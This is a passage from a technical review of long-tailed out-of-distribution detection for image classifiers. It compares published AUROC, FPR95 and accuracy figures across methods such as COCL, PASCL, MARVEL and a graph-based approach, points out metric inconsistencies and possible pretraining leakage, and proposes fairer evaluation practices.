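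2. **Gaussianisation.** The network's batch normalisation layers still hold averages from the pre-training data. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning update these layers on the ID images and auxiliary outliers, while all other layers stay fixed. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in pre-training, but 3 and 2 on the new data. Ignoring the layers' learned scale and shift, a value of 5 becomes 3 with the old statistics and 1 with the new ones. Despite the name, this step matches only the mean and variance and doesn't make the distribution Gaussian.

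3. **The graph.** Every training image and outlier becomes a node. Each node gets links to the images with the most similar features by cosine similarity, seven for CIFAR and two for ImageNet-LT.

4. **The graph convolutional network (GCN).** With $H^{(l)}$ for the features at layer $l$, one row per image, the next layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big).$$

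The matrix $\tilde A$ records the links, including one from each image to itself, and $\tilde D$ holds the number of links per image. Together, the two matrices average each image's features with those of its neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ contains the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The GCN has three layers, so information can travel up to three links. Only the GCN and a final classifier are trained at this stage, using the OE loss.

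5. **Testing.** The method builds a new graph from the test images, ID and OOD together, and uses MSP as the detection score.

Suppose an unclear image of a truck and an unknown image both have a value of 0.3 on a feature typical of trucks, and each image's value is averaged with those of its two neighbours. If the truck's neighbours are clear trucks with values of 0.9, its average is 0.7. If the unknown image's neighbours have values of 0.1 and 0.2, its average is 0.2. The two images now differ on this feature, although they started with the same value.

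The full method reaches an AUROC of 97.43% on CIFAR10-LT and 85.09% on CIFAR100-LT. COCL has the best results among the methods without pre-training in the same table, with 93.28% and 78.25%. On ImageNet-LT, where the full method uses a different pre-trained network, its AUROC is 74.76%, lower than the 78.90% that *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* reports for RSCL.

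### How much the pre-training contributes

The ablations give a fairly clear answer for the CIFAR sets. In one ablation, Udayangani and colleagues replaced the GCN with an ordinary multi-layer network (MLP) of the same size, which treats each image separately. "Tail" is the accuracy on the half of the classes with the fewest training images.

| Version | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | Tail | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | Tail |
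|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE from scratch | 89.77 | 73.86 | 62.80 | 72.91 | 39.51 | 18.04 |
| OE from scratch + GCN | 84.25 | 66.73 | 56.62 | 73.93 | 40.74 | 23.82 |
| Pre-trained, linear classifier | 91.37 | 76.34 | 59.76 | 72.17 | 50.38 | 25.84 |
| + Gaussianisation | 92.59 | 80.23 | 66.28 | 78.01 | 55.66 | 33.38 |
| + Gaussianisation and MLP | 96.73 | 87.63 | 80.61 | 83.83 | 61.62 | 44.13 |
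| + Gaussianisation and GCN | 97.43 | 89.74 | 88.76 | 85.09 | 62.97 | 51.17 |

The MLP version, which has no graph, already achieves about 90% of the AUROC gain over OE on both datasets. Without pre-trained features, the graph makes results worse on CIFAR10-LT and barely helps on CIFAR100-LT. The graph most clearly improves tail accuracy, which is seven to eight points higher than with the MLP, although head accuracy is about four points lower. Averaging with neighbours apparently helps with unclear images from tail classes, such as trucks, more than with images from head classes, such as airplanes, that the network would have recognised anyway.

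Using a better pre-trained network can improve detection more than adding the graph does. A large vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, reached AUROCs of 97.81% and 86.81% without a graph, higher than the ResNet18 reached with one. Adding the GCN to the transformer raised these to 98.34% and 89.26%.

Pre-training also makes the outlier loss less important. When Udayangani and colleagues set the weight of the OE term to zero on CIFAR10-LT, AUROC fell only to 96.95%. The network no longer needed training towards uniform predictions on the outliers, but the Gaussianisation and the graph still used them, so this result doesn't show how the method performs without outliers.

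The graph's remaining advantage depends on having thousands of test images at once. In the main experiments, the test graph contains the whole test set. With random batches on CIFAR100-LT, performance drops steeply:

| Test images per graph | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.09 | 62.97 |
| 8,192 | 83.84 | 59.42 |
| 2,048 | 79.81 | 50.45 |
| 512 | 69.15 | 32.90 |

On CIFAR100-LT, the GCN only ties with the MLP on AUROC in batches of 8,192 images, and it is less accurate. In batches of 512, it does worse than OE from scratch. If half of those 512 images are ID, each of the 100 classes has two or three, so most of an image's seven neighbours must be OOD or from other classes. Udayangani and colleagues describe the method as stable in batches. That is true of CIFAR10-LT, where AUROC is still 95.96% at 512, but not of CIFAR100-LT. The method may also do better on the balanced test sets,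 where a truck has up to 999 other trucks to link to, than it would on a stream of images where trucks stay rare.

### Did the pre-training data contain the test classes?

Udayangani and colleagues say they chose pre-trained models that avoid leaks from the ID and OOD data. But ImageNet has classes in common with CIFAR-10, even though the images may be separate. It includes several kinds of truck and ship, so the network had been trained on many labelled examples of CIFAR-10's tail classes before it was given the 50 truck images in CIFAR10-LT.

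To measure the effect, they removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data. AUROC on CIFAR10-LT fell from 97.43% to 96.55% and accuracy from 89.74% to 87.78%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from general visual features, at least on this dataset. They don't report the same test for CIFAR100-LT, whose classes probably overlap more with ImageNet.

Pre-training can also expose the network to the unknown classes. Tiny ImageNet, one of the six OOD test sets, is a subset of ImageNet's classes, so pre-training taught the network to recognise things that it later had to reject. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the results. On CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC gain over OE is 9.5 points with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set and 8.7 points with CIFAR-100.

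A more serious concern is that the backbone in the ImageNet-LT experiment may have been pre-trained on the images that the benchmark removes to create the long tail. The backbone is a ResNet50 pre-trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels. The experiment may have used one of the published DINO networks, which were trained on the full ImageNet. That dataset has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet-LT and hundreds more images of each tail class.

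Vision-language models such as CLIP are pre-trained on images paired with text. Liu and colleagues mention that these models can be used in OOD detection to collect names for possible unknown classes, and to detect unknowns without any training on the task. On a long-tailed benchmark, such a model would need the same check as the graph method, because a class with five training images in the benchmark may be common in the model's pre-training data.

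### Rare diseases: outliers or classes?

A long tail of rare conditions is normal in medicine. One of the two ways to handle it is the hierarchical outlier detection loss that Roy and colleagues used for dermatology in 2022. According to *MARVEL*, it treats the rare classes as stand-ins for outliers and trains the network to separate them from the common ones. A patient with a rare skin disease would then get a warning instead of a diagnosis, even if the training data included that disease. This suits a system that refers every unusual case to a specialist. But *MARVEL* argues that this loss reduces OOD detection to recognising new classes and misses other changes, such as a different kind of scan.

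MARVEL, a method from July 2026, keeps rare conditions as classes and tries to name them. It covers three long-tailed datasets with an imbalance ratio of 50:

| Dataset | Images | Training images | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFMiD | Retina | 846 | 4 |
| ISIC2019 | Skin lesions | 6,585 | 72 |
| NCT-CRC | Colorectal tissue | 15,555 | 170 |

One ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, supplies the features for four experts. Three of them classify images into the $k$ known classes plus an outlier class. The fourth, the outlier expert, is a single linear layer that only separates in-distribution images from outliers.

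The three classifiers use von Mises-Fisher distributions, as PATT does. For a feature vector $z$ of length 1, the logit of class $c$ is

$$\ell_c(z) = -\log\frac{C_d(\lVert \kappa_c\mu_c + z\rVert)}{C_d(\kappa_c)},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean direction of the class, $\kappa_c$ its concentration and $C_d$ the normalising constant. *MARVEL* presents this as a new classifier, but the formula is the logarithm of PATT's $R_c$ with a temperature of 1. The difference is that PATT uses it in a contrastive loss, while MARVEL uses it to classify.

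For very concentrated classes, the logit approaches the cosine similarity $\mu_c^\top z$, and the boundary between two classes is linear. Otherwise, the logit also depends on the spread of the class. In three dimensions, an image whose $z$ points along the class mean gets a logit of 0.90 if $\kappa = 10$ and 0.43 if $\kappa = 1$. If $z$ is at right angles to the mean, the logit is 0.04 for $\kappa = 10$ and 0.15 for $\kappa = 1$. The compact class therefore has the higher logit for images near its centre, and the diffuse class has the higher logit for images far from both centres.

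Each of the three classifiers trains with a different amount of logit adjustment:

$$L^{\tau} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c\neq y} e^{\ell_c - \ell_y + \tau\log(\pi_c/\pi_y)}\Big), \qquad \tau \in \{0, 1, 2\}.$$

With $\tau = 0$ the classifier favours head classes, with $\tau = 1$ it aims for balance, and with $\tau = 2$ it favours tail classes. MARVEL averages the three sets of class probabilities to choose a label. The OOD score is

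$$S(x) = \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac13\sum_{\tau} p^{\tau}_{k+1}(x) + p_{out}(x)\Big),$$

where $p_{out}$ comes from the outlier expert.

The printed logit seems to lack a scale factor. Because $z$ and the class vectors all have length 1, $\ell_c$ must lie between −1 and 1. On RFMiD, with 16 known classes, no class could then get a probability above about 33%, which is hard to reconcile with the 66% accuracy and good calibration the paper reports. Two such logits can also differ by at most 2, which is less than the margin of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ between the largest and smallest class at $\tau = 1$. Cosine classifiers usually multiply the logits by a constant, and anyone reimplementing MARVEL should check the code for one.

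### Photographs as outliers for medical scans

Over seven runs, MARVEL had higher average AUROC and accuracy than OE, PASCL, EAT, PATT and COCL on all three datasets.

| Dataset | AUROC: best other method → MARVEL | Accuracy | Mean accuracy per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFMiD | 87.38 → 91.09 | 60.30 → 66.49 | 43.94 → 50.52 |
| ISIC2019 | 82.31 → 87.23 | 70.67 → 72.88 | 66.19 → 67.18 |
| NCT-CRC | 83.10 → 90.49 | 71.75 → 77.02 | 84.36 → 89.38 |

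The abstract also gives a 36.90-point reduction in FPR95 (here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted) on NCT-CRC, from EAT's 73.39% to MARVEL's 36.49%. The best other method was COCL at 52.05%, and MARVEL's gain over it was 15.56 points.

Removing the outlier expert lowered AUROC by 9 to 11 points on the three datasets, and accuracy by about 7 to 9 points. Since this expert shares its features with the others, training it must also improve those features.

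The auxiliary outliers come from ImageNet-100, a set of ordinary photographs. This tests how well outliers work when they are nothing like most of the unknowns. The table gives MARVEL's AUROC for each kind of unknown, with the best other method in brackets:

| Unknown images | RFMiD | ISIC2019 | NCT-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 100.00 (100.00) | 100.00 (100.00) | 99.86 (99.98) |
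| Corrupted ID images | 95.75 (87.51) | 96.39 (91.50) | 94.77 (81.87) |
| Related medical images | 99.85 (96.16) | 98.78 (94.01) | 97.07 (94.90) |
| More distant medical images | 100.00 (99.99) | 86.95 (84.00) | 92.58 (93.08) |
| Conditions or tissues left out of training | 59.85 (58.67) | 54.04 (53.35) | 69.18 (62.49) |

Detection is almost perfect on photographs, which resemble the training outliers, but not much better than guessing on conditions absent from the network's training data. The average over the five rows doesn't show this gap because four of them are much easier.

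Some of the easier rows also don't test for unknown classes in the usual sense. A blurred scan of a known eye disease still shows that disease, yet the benchmark counts it as OOD. The related images for ISIC2019 are smartphone photographs of similar skin cancers. Rejecting such images may be sensible in a clinic, but counting them as OOD lets a detector score well by picking up differences in camera or image quality. A similar problem led Yang and colleagues to build SC-OOD.

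Only the last row matches the definition of an unknown class, but its ISIC2019 figure is hard to interpret because the paper lists melanoma both as a known class and as one left out of training. One of these entries is probably a misprint for squamous cell carcinoma, the only one of the dataset's eight categories missing from both lists. If it isn't, part of that test required the detector to reject a condition it had been trained to recognise.

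Images of other diseases could teach a network how an unfamiliar retinal disease differs from a familiar one, but photographs of everyday objects can't. Roy and colleagues use images of rare conditions as outliers, so their classifier doesn't learn to name those conditions. A hospital that wants them named would need outlier images of further diseases that it doesn't need the classifier to recognise.

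## What each approach gains when the results are compared

On CIFAR10-LT, PASCL has an FPR95 of 33.36% in Wang and colleagues' original paper and 42.90% in Miao and colleagues' COCL paper. Its AUROC is 90.99% in both, so the detector didn't get worse. The FPR95 figures differ because Wang and colleagues count rejected ID images, while Miao and colleagues count accepted OOD images. Miao and colleagues mention this difference when they describe their measures, but later papers have put both kinds of figure in the same column.

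### Tables that mix the two definitions

Liu and colleagues compare ImOOD with ten other detectors on the CIFAR sets. Nearly all the figures for those ten match earlier papers to the second decimal, so each row has a traceable source:

| Rows in the ImOOD paper | Matching source | What FPR95 counts | Positives for AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, OECC, EnergyOE, OE, PASCL | Wang and colleagues | ID images rejected | OOD |
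| Open-Sampling, class prior, balanced energy, COCL | Miao and colleagues | OOD images accepted | ID |
| EAT | Wei and colleagues | ID images rejected | OOD |
| PASCL + ImOOD | New result | Probably ID images rejected | Probably OOD |
| COCL + ImOOD | New result | Probably OOD images accepted | Probably ID |

Liu and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted, but six of the ten rows they copied give the share of ID images rejected. Their own two rows also seem to use different definitions. On CIFAR100-LT, COCL with ImOOD has a higher AUROC than PASCL with ImOOD (78.50% against 74.23%) but a worse FPR95 (71.65% against 65.65%). The AUPR of COCL with ImOOD (79.96%) is close to COCL's AP-in (79.37%) and far from COCL's AP-out (73.58%). Perhaps they evaluated each combination with the code of the method it extends.

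One entry is not an FPR95 at all. The ImOOD paper gives the balanced energy loss an FPR95 of 73.10% on CIFAR100-LT. In Miao and colleagues' table, 73.10% is the AP-out of this method, and the next column gives its FPR95 as 74.86%. This table separates the two definitions:

| Method on CIFAR100-LT | FPR95 in the ImOOD paper | ID images rejected | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL | 67.44 | 67.44 | 79.38 |
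| Balanced energy loss | 73.10 | 61.15 | 74.86 |
| COCL | 74.09 | 67.87 (2025 rerun, no calibration) | 74.09 |

In the ImOOD paper, PASCL appears to beat the balanced energy loss by 5.66 points. When the same definition is applied to both, the balanced energy loss is ahead by 6.29 or 4.52 points, depending on which definition is used. The AUPR column overstates COCL's lead over PASCL, putting it at 12.19 points. The lead is 4.53 points if ID images are the positives for both methods and 6.40 points if OOD images are.

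Udayangani and colleagues use one form of AUPR throughout but mix the two kinds of FPR95. On CIFAR100-LT, they list an FPR95 of 61.15% for the balanced energy loss and 74.09% for COCL, which puts the balanced energy loss 13 points ahead. Miao and colleagues, who measured both the same way, found COCL slightly ahead.

The head-class accuracies for COCL in the same table don't look like measurements either. Udayangani and colleagues define the tail as half of the classes, while Miao and colleagues report tail accuracy for the smallest 40%. On all three datasets, doubling the overall accuracy and then subtracting Miao and colleagues' tail accuracy gives exactly the listed head accuracy. For ImageNet-LT the result is 74.17%, by far the highest head accuracy in the table. If the published tail figure covers 40% of the classes, the other 60% average about 66.5%.

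The "class prior" row, which Liu and colleagues took from the COCL paper, is also doubtful. The method of Jiang and colleagues is post-hoc, so it can't change which class the network predicts. Yet the COCL paper lists its accuracy on CIFAR10-LT as 74.33%, compared with 72.17% for plain MSP, so the two rows must come from different networks. Miao and colleagues describe the method as fitting the predictions on outliers to a long-tailed prior during training. The AUROC of 92.08% therefore probably belongs to a network trained on outliers, and is weak evidence of how well the post-hoc correction works.

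The original tables contain some errors. On ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues list OE's accuracy on the remaining ID images as 88.22%, 78.68% and 65.28% when the detector catches 95%, 90% and 80% of OOD images. These are the same numbers as OE's false positive rates at those thresholds, so someone seems to have pasted them into the wrong columns. The paper's claim that PASCL improves ACC95 by 1.33 points on this dataset depends on the 88.22% figure, and Wei and colleagues repeat all three figures in the EAT paper.

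### How much a rerun can change

AUROC and accuracy have the same definition in all these papers, so they are safer to compare. They still depend on who ran the method, especially on ImageNet-LT:

| Method on ImageNet-LT | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain energy loss | 64.76 (Wang and colleagues) | 75.57 (Feng and colleagues) |
| Balanced energy loss | 66.89 (Udayangani and colleagues) | 71.16 (Miao and colleagues) |
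| COCL | 69.93 (Udayangani and colleagues) | 73.87 (Liu and colleagues) |
| OE | 66.33 (Wang and colleagues) | 68.36 (Feng and colleagues) |
| PASCL | 68.00 (Wang and colleagues) | 68.63 (Feng and colleagues) |

COCL's published AUROC on ImageNet-LT is 71.85%. Liu and colleagues noticed that the COCL paper's results on this dataset disagreed with those of Wang and colleagues, particularly on AUPR. They reran COCL from its released code and got 73.87%. The 2.02-point difference is almost three times COCL's published 0.69-point lead over the balanced energy loss.

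Detection scores for the plain energy loss vary by almost 11 points. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, three general-purpose detectors, the energy loss, DAC (75.61%) and SOFL (76.18%), score higher than PASCL, EAT, COCL and TSCL, which were built for long-tailed data. The general-purpose detectors classify less accurately, at 36% to 40% compared with 43% to 45% for the four long-tailed methods. Only RSCL, the paper's own method, is better at both detection and classification.

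The 2022 benchmark had a similar result. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR10-LT experiments, NTOM had a better AUROC than their own method, PASCL (92.89% against 90.99%), and a better FPR95 (29.03% against 33.36%). They chose OE as their main baseline because they considered it arguably the best existing detector on long-tailed data, and their final comparison omits NTOM. PASCL is still the better choice if both detection and classification matter, because NTOM's classification accuracy is about 11 points lower. In the 2025 reruns, the two have almost the same AUROC (90.61% for NTOM and 90.53% for PASCL).

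The standard deviations in these papers come from repeated runs by one group, so they don't measure variation between groups. OE on CIFAR10-LT had a standard deviation of 0.27 points over six runs in 2022, but its mean AUROC was 1.16 points lower in the 2025 reruns. On CIFAR100-LT, the two means differed by only 0.06 points. A gain of about one point is therefore weak evidence that one method is better if the two figures come from different papers, even when both have small standard deviations.

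### The results in one table

The next table gives AUROC and then accuracy for each approach. All rows use a ResNet18 for the CIFAR sets, with an imbalance ratio of 100, and a ResNet50 for ImageNet-LT. The outliers for CIFAR come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the table gives the sample size where the paper states it. The outliers for ImageNet-LT are ImageNet-Extra.

| Approach | Source of the figures | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT | CIFAR outliers | Extra cost |
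|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | Feng and colleagues, 2025 | 88.61 / 73.48 | 72.85 / 39.99 | 68.36 / 43.20 | 300,000 | None |
| PASCL | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 90.99 / 77.08 | 73.32 / 43.10 | 68.00 / 45.49 | Tiny Images | Second forward pass |
| PASCL, no second branch | Feng and colleagues, 2025 | 90.53 / 75.94 | 73.10 / 39.95 | 68.63 / 45.29 | 300,000 | None at test time |
| PATT | He and colleagues, 2024 | 91.62 / 84.77 | 76.25 / 50.07 | 74.13 / 55.14 | Tiny Images | Feature rescaling |
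| Balanced energy + second branch | Choi and colleagues, 2023; ImageNet-LT from Miao and colleagues | 92.56 / 81.37 | 77.75 / 45.66 | 71.16 / 50.42 | 30,000 | Fine-tuning, second forward pass |
| AdaptOD | Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | 94.69 / – | 81.93 / – | 74.32 / – | Tiny Images | Updates from test inputs |
| EAT | Wei and colleagues, 2023 | 92.87 / 81.31 | 75.45 / 46.23 | 69.84 / 46.79 | 300,000 | Three heads, fine-tuning |
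| EAT, no fine-tuning | Feng and colleagues, 2025 | 90.98 / 78.74 | 72.97 / 42.71 | 69.55 / 43.74 | 300,000 | Three heads |
| COCL | Miao and colleagues, 2023 | 93.28 / 81.56 | 78.25 / 46.41 | 71.85 / 51.11 | Tiny Images | Almost none at test time |
| COCL, no calibration | Feng and colleagues, 2025 | 91.66 / 74.87 | 74.68 / 41.80 | 72.10 / 42.71 | 300,000 | None at test time |
| COCL + ImOOD | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 93.55 / 81.83 | 78.50 / 46.80 | 75.84 / 52.43 | Tiny Images | Extra layer in training |
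| RSCL | Feng and colleagues, 2025 | 93.46 / 79.14 | 76.11 / 42.81 | 78.90 / 46.19 | 300,000 | Outlier selection in training |
| Graph on pre-trained features | Udayangani and colleagues, 2025 | 97.43 / 89.74 | 85.09 / 62.97 | 74.76 / 51.57 | Tiny Images | Pre-training, graph of test images |

AdaptOD's accuracy is one to two points above that of the balanced energy loss once both use logit adjustment.

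The papers obtained their baselines in different ways. Feng and colleagues' baseline figures differ from the published ones, so they appear to have rerun almost all of them. MSP on ImageNet-LT is an exception, since all four figures match the 2022 paper. Wei and colleagues say they took their baselines directly from Wang and colleagues. Udayangani and colleagues copied most of their CIFAR detection baselines from earlier papers and ran only the pre-trained ones themselves.

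The newest results can't be compared directly with those in the table. *MARVEL* (July 2026) uses medical images with an imbalance ratio of 50, and the 2026 study by Peng, Chen and Gu uses different OOD sets.

### Gains that other methods could share

Several methods in the table use logit adjustment somewhere, and it accounts for much of the difference in accuracy. Choi and colleagues provide the clearest case. Adding PASCL's second stage to the balanced energy loss raised accuracy on CIFAR10-LT from 76.22% to 81.37%, while AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 stayed exactly the same. Other methods gain accuracy in similar ways:

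| Method and its form of logit adjustment | CIFAR10-LT accuracy: without → with | CIFAR100-LT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PASCL, second branch | 76.20 → 77.08 | 40.33 → 43.10 |
| Balanced energy, second branch | 76.22 → 81.37 | 41.05 → 45.66 |
| EAT, fine-tuning | 78.49 → 81.31 | 43.34 → 46.23 |
| COCL, calibration at inference | 75.20 → 81.56 | 42.46 → 46.41 |

The balanced energy loss, EAT and COCL train on outliers in very different ways, but their classifier accuracy is nearly the same after adjustment. On CIFAR10-LT, they differ by up to 3.3 points before adjustment, and all three are between 81.31% and 81.56% afterwards. On CIFAR100-LT, the range shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.75.

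PASCL doesn't fit this pattern on CIFAR10-LT, where the second branch adds only 0.88 points. The balanced energy loss starts from almost the same accuracy and gains 5.15 points. The two groups may have run the second stage with different settings, or the balanced energy loss may produce features that work better with logit adjustment. Rerunning PASCL's second stage with the settings of Choi and colleagues would help decide between these explanations.

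RSCL's lower accuracy is hard to judge for the same reason. It doesn't use logit adjustment, and its 79.14% on CIFAR10-LT is the highest in the table among methods that train from scratch without it. Adding the second branch might bring it above 81%, but Feng and colleagues don't report this combination.

Some detection gains are also available to every method. Fine-tuning an already trained network with the plain energy loss gives an AUROC of 91.92% on CIFAR10-LT and 76.40% on CIFAR100-LT. PASCL and PATT score lower on both datasets, and EAT and RSCL score lower on CIFAR100-LT. These results come from different papers, and some of the differences are tiny. But a new method that beats only OE (72.91% on CIFAR100-LT) may still be no better at detection than the 2020 energy loss with a better training schedule.

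The approaches also share a gain from pre-training. Udayangani and colleagues fine-tuned their pre-trained ResNet18 and used MSP as the score, without the graph. This combination reached an AUROC of 94.10% and an accuracy of 85.66% on CIFAR10-LT, and an AUROC of 79.04% and an accuracy of 56.02% on CIFAR100-LT. In the table, only AdaptOD and the full graph method detect out-of-distribution inputs better on these two datasets. On ImageNet-LT, where the pre-trained network was different, the same combination had an AUROC of 72.27%, lower than several methods trained from scratch.

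### What is left for each method

The fairest estimate of a method's own contribution compares two systems that differ only in that part. The following table collects the closest comparisons available, as gains in AUROC:

| Added part | Compared with | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL's contrastive loss | OE | +1.22 | +0.41 |
| Class weighting of the energy loss | Fine-tuned plain energy loss | +0.64 | +1.35 |
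| COCL's two training losses | Plain outlier class | +1.83 | +2.53 |
| ImOOD's correction | COCL | +0.27 | +0.25 |
| AdaptOD's training loss | COCL with the same test-time update | +0.80 | +2.12 |
| RSCL's temperature and outlier selection | The same losses without them | – | +1.96 |
| Graph | Ordinary network on the same features | +0.70 | +1.26 |

Most of these gains are between 0.5 and 2.5 points. They are much smaller than the differences between the top and bottom of the previous table, which also include the effects of fine-tuning, logit adjustment, pre-training and information from test inputs.

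PASCL's gain on CIFAR100-LT is only about 1.3 times its standard error, given the published spreads over six runs. ImOOD's gain over COCL on the CIFAR sets is even less certain, because the COCL figures come from another paper. On ImageNet-LT, where Liu and colleagues ran both systems themselves, ImOOD gains 1.97 points over COCL.

On CIFAR100-LT, the AUROC gain of COCL without calibration over Feng and colleagues' plain outlier class shrinks from 2.53 points to 0.75 in the 2025 reruns (74.68% against 73.93%). The smaller gain is about the size of COCL's standard deviation in those runs (0.65). On CIFAR10-LT, the gain over DAC is 1.75 points, almost the same as in the original paper.

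RSCL's advantage is better supported within its own paper. On CIFAR10-LT, its AUROC is 1.40 points higher than that of TSCL, the next-best method, and both standard deviations are below 0.1. On CIFAR100-LT, it leads COCL by 1.43 points, nearly five times the standard error of the difference. But Feng and colleagues ran all these experiments themselves and left out COCL's calibration. When calibration is included, COCL is ahead on CIFAR100-LT.

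PATT isn't in the table of added parts because its ablation starts from an implausibly weak baseline. Its strongest result is its accuracy on the CIFAR sets, which is about three to four points higher than that of the other methods that report accuracy and don't use pre-training. Its training recipe may explain part of this lead.

### Where all the approaches stay weak

With CIFAR100-LT as the ID data, the methods differ greatly on house numbers but hardly at all on the objects of CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for three of the six OOD sets:

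| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE (2022) | 62.23 | 68.04 | 77.61 |
| PASCL | 62.33 | 68.20 | 80.19 |
| EAT | 61.62 | 68.34 | 83.11 |
| Balanced energy loss | 59.40 | 71.42 | 88.66 |
| COCL | 62.05 | 71.87 | 89.20 |
| RSCL | 63.14 | 69.96 | 85.31 |
| Graph on pre-trained features | 75.08 | 80.06 | 97.02 |

Without pre-training, AUROC on SVHN varies by almost 12 points between methods, and COCL does best. On CIFAR-10 it varies by less than 4 points, and only PASCL and RSCL beat the OE figure from 2022, by 0.10 and 0.91 points. To detect 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, RSCL would have to reject 77% of the known images and the balanced energy loss 85%, compared with 95% for random guessing. The small improvement on CIFAR-10 is hard to see in an average over six sets because SVHN, Textures, LSUN and Places365 contribute most of the improvement.

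Two approaches do better, and both use information that the others lack. AdaptOD (72.77% on this pair of datasets) learns from the test inputs, and the graph method uses pre-trained features and the whole test set. Outliers from Tiny Images may contain too little information about the boundary between CIFAR-100's classes and similar new ones. The long tail could also be responsible, but Choi and colleagues report their balanced CIFAR-100 results only as averages over the six sets, so those results can't separate the two causes.

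ImageNet-LT remains difficult for every approach. RSCL has the highest AUROC in the comparison, 78.90%, but its FPR95 is 73.04%, meaning that it rejects almost three quarters of the known images when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. The other methods that clearly define FPR95 this way have higher values. When PASCL catches 95% of the unknown images, it rejects 87.53% of the known ones and labels 89.55% of the rest correctly. This means it accepts and correctly labels only about 11% of all known images, and EAT just under 10%. The accuracies in the main table, about 45%, are calculated without rejecting any images.

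### What a fair test would report

A fair test would start every method from the same network and use the same outliers, augmentation and total training time. It would run each method with and without logit adjustment, because logit adjustment is part of COCL and EAT, and using it for only some methods distorts the accuracy comparison. Methods that learn from test inputs would need a separate comparison, repeated with different proportions of OOD images in the test set. The baselines should include both OE and the fine-tuned plain energy loss.

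The results should include both forms of FPR95 and both forms of AUPR, along with the number of ID and OOD images, and each OOD set should have its own row. Publishing the score of each test image would let anyone compute all the measures.

The most important missing result is the rejection rate of each class at one shared threshold. Miao and colleagues test head and tail classes separately, but they set a different threshold for each group so that it keeps 95% of that group. On CIFAR10-LT, COCL accepts 34.30% of OOD images in the tail test and 19.59% in the head test. A detector in use has one threshold, so these figures can't be used to work out how many images of a tail class, such as trucks, it would reject. Shin and Chung's results for rare classes come closer because they set the threshold on the OOD images, which makes it the same for every class.

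For a shared threshold $t$, the two useful quantities for each class $c$ are

$$R_c = \frac{\#\{x \text{ in class } c : S(x) > t\}}{\#\{x \text{ in class } c\}}, \qquad A_c = \frac{\#\{x \text{ OOD} : S(x) \le t,\ \hat y(x) = c\}}{\#\{x \text{ OOD}\}},$$

where $S$ is the OOD score and $\hat y$ the predicted class. $R_c$ is the share of the class that the detector rejects, and $A_c$ is the share of unknown images that it accepts under that class's name. Together they would reveal whether a method reduces both errors or only moves them to other classes. COCL's calibration, for example, could lower $R_c$ for trucks while raising $A_c$ for trucks.

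The paper would also have to specify which ID images it used to set the threshold. In CIFAR10-LT, the last five classes make up about 7% of the training images. If the validation images have the same proportions, a threshold that keeps 95% of them could reject 70% of the images from those five classes. On the balanced test set, the same detector would reject 35% of all ID images. Choosing the threshold on balanced validation data avoids this, but it requires extra images of the rare classes.

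The rejection rate for a single class is uncertain when the class has few test images. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.7 points with the 1,000 test images per class in CIFAR-10, 2.2 points with the 100 in CIFAR-100 and 3.1 points with the 50 in ImageNet-LT. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-LT, it would make sense to report rates for groups of classes with similar training sizes, using the same groups in every paper.
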